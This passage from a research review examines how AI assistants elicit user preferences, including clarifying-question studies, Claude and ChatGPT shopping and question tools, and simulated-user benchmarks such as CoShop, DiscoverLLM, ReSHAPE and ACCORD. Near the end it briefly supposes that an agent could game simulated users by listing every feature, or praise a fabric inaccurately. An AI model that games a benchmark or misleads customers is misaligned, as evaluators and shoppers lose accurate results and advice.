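About 40 people tested each version of the system by answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved faster than those of a version in which GPT-4 made up its own comparisons. However, when GPT-4 made the predictions instead of the Bayesian procedure, open questions did far better than either kind of comparison. OPEN's advantage therefore seems to have come from a good statistical method for using comparisons rather than from comparisons being more informative.

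People also ranked the ten topics by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly compared with the weights OPEN learned. This result is consistent with decision analysts' long-standing complaints about questions on importance.

The formula in step 5 depends on all five presuppositions. The list of ten topics has to be complete, so the formula can't represent someone who reads only about chess. The reader has to know what an article on each topic would offer her. Her weights have to be fixed and add up, so she can't like science and politics but hate reading about science policy. The weights behind her answers also have to be the ones she uses when she reads the news. The test could hardly check this last presupposition because it also consisted of comparisons.

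These assumptions are fairly safe for news, but OPEN cannot detect when they fail. In one version, people saw the options in OPEN's own notation, without GPT-4's translation, and the predictions were much worse. One participant reported being "thoroughly confused" but having worked it out and "clicked accordingly". OPEN gave that person's clicks as much weight as anyone else's. It would do the same with the first-time boot buyer's answers, and because its questions are efficient, it would reach the wrong conclusion about fit sooner.

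### Asking in order

OPEN picks whichever question is most informative, even if it doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to begin with general questions and move on to specific ones.

The researchers started with written profiles of film viewers, which a language model had produced from the viewers' past ratings. Another model sorted the facts in each profile from general to specific and wrote a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then deleted the facts one by one, starting with the most specific, and paired each incomplete profile with the question that would reveal the fact just deleted. A small model trained on these pairs learned to ask about genres and decades first, then directors, then details such as special effects.

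The researchers tested it on simulated users, which were language models that looked up their answers in a finished profile. After up to ten questions, they compared the profile the model had built with the original, using a standard measure of shared wording called ROUGE. The score rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after it.

Nobody in this test could be confused, because a simulated user with a complete profile always has an answer. A real viewer who has never thought about "visual style" might answer arbitrarily. If a profile didn't contain an answer, the simulated user said it didn't know, and the system recorded "No Preference". With real people, the system would record Anna's missing fact, Ben's indecision and Clara's indifference in the same way.

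Going from general to specific may still be a good way to question people, since it starts with what they are most likely to know. But Li and colleagues found that simulated users were a useful guide to how real people would respond to different questioning methods only for articles and email addresses, not for moral questions. CoPref and DiscoverLLM also use simulated users, but they are supported by human studies as well.

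### Telling people what the system has inferred

An answer to a comparison question doesn't include the reason for the choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that she wanted small classes, but a statistical model fitted to her choice could just as easily show a preference for names near the start of the alphabet.

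Their remedy is to tell people what the system has inferred and let them correct it. A language model first generates reasons for choosing each of many options in a given field, and groups these reasons into ten attributes. For films, the attributes included emotional depth, humour and suspense. After each choice, the system picks three attributes on which the two options differed a lot and displays what it has inferred about the person's taste in each, such as that they love emotional films. In one version, people could keep or remove each inference. In another, they could adjust it on a scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

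The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices, and the system tried to predict choices it hadn't yet seen:

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using the ten named attributes instead of ten random ones | 8.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Further gain when people kept or removed statements | 4.5 points | None |
| Further gain when people changed the levels | 2.3 points | 2.6 points |

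The corrections helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, which is when a shop or an assistant has the least information about someone.

This method could catch mistakes that more comparisons would miss. If the first-time boot buyer chose boot A, the system would tell her that she didn't seem to mind a poor fit, because fit is the largest difference between the boots. She would learn that boots vary in fit, and could ask why it mattered. The shirt buyer could reply that she had no view on durability and had just disliked the word "viscose".

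People may accept a statement because it sounds right. People who kept or removed statements about films preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one made without their corrections, but it predicted their choices no better. So when an assistant asks "have I understood you?", a "yes" is weaker evidence of understanding than it might seem.

### Checking less after answering

After answering an assistant's questions, a person still has to judge what it recommends. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the questions affect that judgement in *Is That Clear?*. They split 180 people into two equal groups and gave each person three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York.

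Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a matter of taste. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but the person could choose whether to fit it herself or have someone else do it. In one group, the assistant asked about taste in two of the three parts before it answered, and in the other it answered straight away.

These questions were better than "viscose or lyocell?" because each option came with a benefit and a downside. People who fitted the lock themselves would have to deal with the door if it stuck, while people who had someone else fit the lock would pay for the visit. GPT-5 wrote three versions of each question, and two researchers rated them to pick the best.

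The researchers had prepared the answers in advance. Each person received three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, an answer might respect a person's wish to fit a lock herself but recommend one whose mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. She could spot the error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements beside it. The researchers chose this kind of error because people noticed it more easily than factual errors. In a trial run with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and one found a factual error.

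| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Answers that broke a requirement, accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers for which people requested a change to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me", out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
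| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People who had answered questions were happier and checked less. Their review times don't include the time they spent on the questions, so they may not have saved time overall. They also named the broken requirement less often, in 30% of faulty answers compared with 38%, but the difference could be due to chance. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the assistant.

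With questions, people accepted more of both the correct and the faulty answers, but they were about as good at telling the two apart. They accepted correct answers 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points without questions. Accepting more answers might be a reasonable trade with an assistant that seldom made mistakes, but two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were wrong.

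However, people were more lenient about errors in the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the answers with such an error, but only 43% of those with an error in the other part, which is close to the 39% in the group that got no questions. They also named errors in the part it had asked about less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%. For example, someone who had just discussed how to fit the lock was more likely to miss that it would arrive too late.

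The question alone may not explain why people checked less. When the assistant asked about part of a decision, its answer on that part followed the person's choice. For the part it didn't ask about, and for all the answers given to the other group, the computer picked one of the two tastes at random. People may have checked less because the question made the matter feel settled, or because the answer suited them. Zheng and colleagues suspect that both contributed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the questions and then ignore some of the replies, or tailor answers to tastes that people had stated weeks earlier.

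The drop in requests for changes is similarly ambiguous. People probably asked for fewer changes because their answers had revealed something they cared about. But people who chose to fit their own lock may also have liked the idea more after choosing it, as the students did with their chosen jobs.

### Multiple-choice questions in current assistants

Commercial assistants already ask questions like these. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how Claude does this. When a task could be done in several ways, Claude pauses and writes multiple-choice questions, which the developer's program displays. Each option has a short label and a description. In the guide's example, Claude asks how to format output and offers "Summary", described as "Brief overview", and "Detailed", described as "Full explanation". The program sends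 the label of the chosen option back to Claude.

According to Anthropic's guide, Claude can ask up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options. Developers can let it attach a picture to each option, which it does for choices such as page layouts and colour schemes. They can also add an "Other" option with space to type an answer, and the guide's sample program accepts "i don't know". A similar tool from LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, always includes "Other".

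Describing each option is better than only naming it, and for a colour scheme a picture is better still. But the descriptions in Anthropic's example, unlike those in Zheng's experiment, don't mention a downside. How people can say they don't know also matters, as it did when pollsters asked about an invented law. Typing "i don't know" into a box takes more effort and confidence than clicking a button.

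OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a tool that first asks about things like the budget, who the product is for and which features are important. It then shows products, which the user can mark "More like this" or "Not interested", and ends with a buyer's guide that explains the trade-offs. People can answer most of the first questions, but they see the explanation only after reacting to the products. A reviewer for The Next Web (2025) complained that the tool showed each product's brand and price but almost nothing else to help with the choice, and that the screens moved on if the user paused too long.

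A later help page, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, tells users they can ask ChatGPT to compare products and explain trade-offs, and doesn't mention an initial round of questions. Relying on users to ask suits people who know there is a trade-off to ask about, but the first-time boot buyer wouldn't think to ask how fit compares with price.

These companies' guides don't report how often users pick an option they don't understand, how often they choose "Other", or whether they would choose differently after an explanation. Zheng's participants rated the questions useful and said they took little effort, but the boot buyer would say the same about "the cheap pair or the light pair?" A company could find out more by asking a small sample of users, just after they choose, how they think the options differ.

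Anthropic's guide mentions that Claude might need to ask which database to use for a new project. A programmer may have a good reason to prefer one, and would be annoyed if Claude didn't ask. Someone building a first website for a bakery could only guess, but would know how many orders the bakery takes in a day.

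## Tests of AI agents on simulated users who do not yet know what they want

An assistant that serves both the programmer and the bakery owner has to notice which questions each of them can answer. To test whether an assistant can do this, researchers need users who don't yet know what they want, and they need to know what those users would want if they understood the options. Researchers usually can't know this about real people, so in 2026 several groups tested agents on simulated users, which are programs with hidden preferences that they can't express at first.

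In tests with simulated users, researchers decide what each user wants and what enables the user to express it. This lets them score an agent exactly, but some of their results follow from those decisions rather than from observations of people.

### A shopper that learns about features

Saracay and colleagues built a simulated shopper called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences". Each shopper has a target item, and its preferences match that item's features. If the target is a blue lyocell shirt for £20, the shopper prefers blue, lyocell and a price of up to £20. At the start it can express only a few of these preferences. The set it can express, called its preference state, grows during the conversation and never shrinks.

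Most earlier tests used simulated users that could answer any question, so an agent did best by asking as many as possible. CoPref's shoppers need different help with different features. The researchers took the three categories from economists' work on how buyers judge goods:

| Kind of feature | What enables the shopper to state a preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question, an example or an explanation | Size |
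| Experience | An example | Pattern, for most of the simulated shoppers |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell |

If an agent asks this shopper "viscose or lyocell?", the shopper replies that it doesn't know yet or is open to anything. Showing the shopper lyocell shirts doesn't help. It can answer only after the agent explains the fabrics.

To check the idea on people, the researchers asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Only 28% said they were very familiar with sweaters. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% asked for both kinds of help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Gender was the only feature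 for which everyone chose the same option.

This is good evidence that shoppers can't answer some questions straight away and will admit it if given a button for it, but weaker evidence for CoPref's other rules. The researchers counted any typed answer as a preference, so someone who read two sentences about raglan shoulders and typed "raglan" counted as a success, whether or not she would like the sweater. Participants also chose their own form of help, so we can't tell whether examples would have worked for those who asked for an explanation. And the researchers assumed that anyone who answered at once already had a preference, which is the mistake the shop made with the shirt buyer.

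### Finding one item among thousands

Saracay and colleagues then used CoPref to build a test called CoShop. They based 300 simulated shoppers on real customers' records, with 100 each for H&M clothes, films and books. The target was usually the customer's latest purchase or something they had recently rated highly.

The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences it has formed by that point. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target:

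| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

The test is strict because the clothes catalogue has 37,570 items and a nearly identical shirt counts as a failure, so a low score doesn't mean that most of the recommendations were bad. But the models could search well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it was given all the shopper's preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to CoPref's shoppers.

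The success rate fell both because the conversations were short and because the shoppers couldn't answer many of the questions. GPT-5.2's results help to separate these causes. The model averaged 57.0% with shoppers that could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref's shoppers. Short conversations were therefore a serious obstacle even when shoppers knew exactly what they wanted, and the shoppers' ignorance roughly halved the success rate.

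The agents almost never explained anything, even though their instructions summarised the three kinds of feature. The median number of explanations per conversation was zero for all five models. Only about a quarter of the clothing preferences, and fewer of the film and book preferences, required an explanation, which limits how much the lack of explanations matters. Most preferences required an example. The agents did show examples but described them badly, often repeating what the shopper had already asked for.

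When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions with complete lists of each item's features, the simulated shoppers helped by GPT-4.1-mini formed 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and the model's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. People may benefit less from such lists, because a simulated shopper can form up to five new preferences in a turn however long the list is, while a real customer would probably stop reading a long list before the end.

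GPT-5.2, by contrast, ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. With one film viewer, it spent several turns asking how strict each stated preference was. These questions would suit someone who knew exactly what she wanted, but they didn't help this viewer think of anything new. Newer models have since come out and may explain more or stop later.

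### Customers who can't name a budget

CoShop's simulated shoppers struggle with questions partly because of how the researchers sorted the features. The researchers had no record of what the real customers knew, so they inferred it from what the customers had bought. If blue clothes' share of a customer's purchases was more than twice their share of the catalogue, the simulated shopper based on that customer could say it wanted blue when asked. If the two shares were similar, it needed an example. If the share of purchases was less than half the share of the catalogue, or the customer had never bought blue, it needed an explanation.

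This method produces some odd simulated users. Saracay and colleagues give price as an example of a feature people can discuss without help, but only 14% of their simulated clothes shoppers could name a budget when asked. Another 60% had to see examples first, and 26% needed a technical explanation. No shopper could say whether a garment should be waterproof until it saw one, and no simulated reader could name the author it wanted without an explanation. A real customer might buy clothes at many prices because she has more money in some months than others, but she would still know what she could spend today.

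The program that interpreted the agents' messages may also have put questions at a disadvantage, because it interpreted only 74% of questions correctly, compared with 94% of recommended items. So CoShop shows that agents do badly when many of their questions go unanswered, but it probably exaggerates how often that would happen in a real shop.

### Offering options to a writer

Someone who wants help with a poem may not be missing any information that an assistant could explain, unlike a shop customer who doesn't know about fabric. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who asks for a personal essay in a "unique" tone but isn't sure what kind when the assistant asks. She finds an emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant, and only later realises that she wants to reveal something personal with restraint.

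To train models for this situation, the researchers collected existing stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed what each work contained and then made each item gradually vaguer, so that the items formed trees. A branch might run from the vague "an animal" to "a pet" to the more specific "a cat". The simulated user begins with some of the vaguest items and has to reach "a pet" before it can reach "a cat".

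The simulated user moves along a branch when the assistant's reply includes the next detail, either in a draft or in a question. Asking "Would you like a cat?" helps, but asking "What kind of pet?" doesn't, because the user can't answer it. A few near misses, such as drafts about dogs and rabbits, can also bring the user closer to realising that it wants a cat.

The assistant earns one point for each detail that the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply. For most of the training, the penalty is 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond 250. A 650-token reply that leads the user to discover two details therefore earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 points.

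Kim and colleagues used these rewards to train two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They measured the share of hidden details that users discovered in five turns, leaving out details that every model or no model had uncovered. In creative writing, the best trained version of Qwen scored 45.2%, compared with 39.0% for an untrained version instructed to help users discover what they wanted. Training raised Llama's best score from 45.6% to 51.6% for drawings but didn't improve it for technical writing.

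Given those instructions, the untrained Qwen model offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. The untrained Llama model mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score for drawings fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. The two models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison of options with questions. The simulated user's rules also ensured that broad questions would fail.

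Still, the results are consistent with the view that it helps to name options in some questions. If the assistant asks "Should the story happen in a cyberpunk city, a fishing village or a space station?", a writer can picture and react to all three without doing any research. If it asks "What setting do you want?", she has to think of settings herself. "Viscose or lyocell?" also names options, but the shirt buyer can't picture how either fabric would feel. The rules of DiscoverLLM, as the researchers call their method, suit stories better than fabrics, because under them merely naming lyocell could make the buyer realise that she wanted it.

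Constantly offering options didn't work well either. One version of Qwen, trained only to imitate good conversations, often offered options or asked questions three turns in a row. In creative writing, it uncovered slightly less of what the simulated users wanted than the original model did without instructions. The most successful version switched more often between offering several directions and developing one.

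Kim and colleagues also had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen. The trained version was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 84% of its users, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the version with instructions. These percentages are consistent with groups of 25, which would mean that 21 people gave the trained version such a rating and 20 gave one to the original. Some people said that the trained version anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming. Its users also tended to be happier with their finished writing, but the evidence that training helped them find out what they wanted is much weaker than the simulated scores suggest.

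The researchers checked these conversations for changes of mind because their simulated user never changes its mind. They found real reversals in only four of the 75, such as a switch from free verse to rhyme. This supports the assumption that people tend to become more specific as they go. It doesn't show that people had their preferences from the start, since a writer who adopted the model's first suggestion would have no reason to reverse it.

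### Trade-offs missing from a request

People can know what they like on every attribute and still write a request that rules out options they would gladly accept. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, imagine a traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept lower ratings for meals at less than half the price. If a planning program treats 3.8 as a strict rule, it will never find her those cheaper meals.

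In the ReSHAPE test, an agent works with a simulated traveller to revise a travel request before another program plans the trip. The agent can write a trade-off into the request, such as a minimum rating of 3.8 that drops to 3.3 when the average meal costs less than $30.

The simulated traveller's hidden preferences follow a version of the additive model, with a penalty for going over budget. The traveller accepts any trip that is at least about as good as the best trip its original request allows, as long as the trip meets one firm requirement. The researchers can work out which possible trips are acceptable, so they can score the revised request on recall and precision. Recall is the share of acceptable trips that the request allows, and precision is the share of allowed trips that are acceptable. Clearly good or bad trips count for more than borderline ones. A combined score from 0 to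 100 is low if either measure is low.

One test case is a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah on a budget of $1,400. The request limits restaurants to an average of two cuisines each, and only three of the 23 available restaurants list so few. The traveller cares little about the number of cuisines and a lot about the cost of meals, which the request doesn't mention. Only seven of the nearly 52,000 acceptable trips satisfy the request.

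An agent that could only ask questions used all ten of them without changing the request. When it asked about cuisines, the traveller replied that it generally preferred fewer. This was true, but it didn't show how readily the traveller would accept more cuisines in exchange for cheaper meals. Similarly, the shirt buyer's sincere remark that durability matters more to her than price doesn't show how much more she would pay for a durable shirt. Another agent showed the traveller trips that broke the request. The traveller accepted one whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, so the agent loosened the limit on cuisines. After the agent had shown ten such trips, the revised request allowed 47,420 trips, of which 41% were acceptable.

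Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on 88 trips, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the agent. Each method that consulted the traveller had ten units of feedback, and one answer or one reaction to a trip cost one unit:

| Method | Combined score | Recall | Precision | Planner found an acceptable trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 0.7 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12% |
| Revise without consulting the traveller | 3.5 | 22.9 | 6.9 | 19% |
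| Ask questions | 5.3 | 9.6 | 14.7 | 22% |
| Show single trips outside the request | 15.0 | 43.6 | 14.2 | 35% |
| Show pairs of trips to test a trade-off | 12.3 | 28.6 | 14.6 | 26% |
| Reference, with one good trade-off added | 21.5 | 53.8 | 26.5 | 55% |

The combined score is an average over the trips, so it can't be calculated directly from the average recall and precision. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, asking scored 2.6, and the two methods of showing trips scored 13.8 and 12.1.

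Asking questions did badly partly because the rules let the agent ask only which direction the traveller preferred on one attribute, or how important that attribute was. It couldn't ask about a trade-off, such as "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" A decision analyst would expect questions about single attributes to miss trade-offs. The test shows that showing trips works better than asking such questions, but not whether it works better than asking about trade-offs directly.

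The feedback budget also favours showing trips, because judging a whole itinerary used no more of it than answering a question about cuisines. A person would need much longer to read about the transport, the room and every meal. When Hui and Boutilier had people use toolbars instead of imagining them, the sessions took four times as long. A comparison would be fairer for real travellers if each method had the same number of minutes.

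When agents could choose their own methods, they rarely showed trips to the traveller. The researchers tested 14 systems, which combined four agent programs with six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. The agents spent three quarters of their actions asking questions and checking trips without the traveller, and about a tenth showing trips. Systems that showed more trips outside the traveller's request tended to recover more of the trips the traveller would accept.

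However, showing trips didn't always lead to a better holiday. Gemini's planner found an acceptable trip 35% of the time after the agent showed single trips, about as often as when the same model chose its own approach. Showing trips had made the request broader, but the broader request also allowed many bad trips. It's also unclear whether single trips or pairs work better. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner instead, showing pairs led to an acceptable trip 40% of the time, compared with 34% for single trips.

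To check their simulated traveller, Zhang and colleagues had 20 students read a traveller's priorities and choose between trips on that traveller's behalf. When a trip outside the request offered the trade-off that the researchers had planted, students chose it 42 times out of 60. When such a trip instead compensated with something the traveller didn't care about, they chose it 11 times out of 60. Most students agreed with the simulated traveller in 11 of the 12 scenarios, and they split evenly in the other.

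The students therefore judged trade-offs much as the program did, but the researchers had told them what the traveller valued, as Shubatt and Yang did with phone plans. The study can't show whether people know their own trade-offs or how they would answer the agent's questions. The researchers also kept only the requests to which they could add a useful trade-off, so the test doesn't measure how often real travellers leave one out.

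### Preferences that appear when an agent mentions something

ReSHAPE's traveller has the same preferences throughout, even though its request is incomplete. In *ACCORD* (2026), some preferences, called triggered preferences, appear only after the agent mentions something relevant. For example, a person buying running shoes may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates but want them once the agent describes a shoe that has one. If the agent asks a general question such as "is there anything else you want?", the simulated user deflects it.

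The test has 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. The simulated users also leave ordinary preferences unstated, are flexible about some of them, and want some things that don't exist, in which case the agent has to negotiate an alternative. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude did best overall. With the standard instructions, it scored 0.80 out of 1 on ordinary unstated preferences in shopping, but only 0.23 on triggered ones. No other model did better on triggered preferences in shopping, and Llama scored 0.09. The researchers describe triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both shopping and travel, but in travel three of the five models did worse on preferences that were impossible to satisfy than on triggered ones.

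The low shopping scores also rest on only about 35 triggered preferences, some of them strange. In a sample task, a shopper wants a 19-serving pack of protein powder but reveals this only if the agent mentions that size. People do discover that they want features they had never heard of, but many seem unlikely to discover a preference for 19 servings. An agent could explain protein powder very well and have no reason to mention that pack size.

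The researchers also tried instructing agents to consider, before each step, whether they were unsure about the user's preferences. This made little consistent difference, perhaps because it is easier for an agent to check whether it knows a user's shoe size than to think of a feature that neither it nor the user has mentioned. The researchers conclude that agents will need training rather than better instructions. Kim and colleagues improved their models through training, though the gains with real people were small.

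### How simulated users differ from people

These tests differ in what happens when an agent names an option. Suppose the agent asks, "Do you want shoes with or without a carbon-fibre plate?" In ACCORD, the simulated user reveals its preference once the agent mentions the plate. DiscoverLLM's user could also realise that it wanted one, if it had already reached the right branch. But if CoPref treated the plate as a credence feature, its shopper would say that it didn't know yet. Each response is plausible for some people, and a real runner might also say "with" because carbon fibre sounds fast.

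None of the simulated users is designed to make that last kind of mistake. CoPref's shopper is supposed to say it doesn't know when it can't answer, so its agent misses information but doesn't store a guess as a preference. Real people often answer anyway, as they did when pollsters asked about an invented law. CoShop may therefore underestimate the harm of a bad question, though it probably exaggerates how many questions are unanswerable.

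Simulated users are also easier to teach than people. CoPref's shopper can learn about a feature from one mention and never forgets it, and ReSHAPE's traveller judges its tenth itinerary as carefully as its first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users can behave differently from real ones, and cite two other papers from 2026 about this problem. An agent trained on such users might learn to list every feature of every shirt, which would score well in the simulation but drive real customers away.

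The quality of an explanation also hardly matters to these simulated users. In CoPref, an explanation about fabric enables the shopper to state the preference set by its target item. If the target is a viscose shirt, the shopper will ask for viscose even after the agent inaccurately praises lyocell, while a real customer might buy the lyocell. A high score on CoShop therefore doesn't show whether an agent explains fabrics fairly.

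All four tests share this limitation because the researchers fix in advance what the user will want. Kim and colleagues say that they model the discovery of preferences rather than their construction, and Zhang and colleagues note that real travellers may change their preferences as they see more trips. CoPref's agent can only help the shopper reach a target that already exists, although the name suggests construction. The tests therefore suit people like Anna, who lacks only a fact about the shirts, and not people like Ben, who has the facts but no settled preference for an agent to find.

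Researchers could study people like Ben by having the agent give its facts in different orders, adapting the earlier idea of lending customers the two fabrics in different orders.
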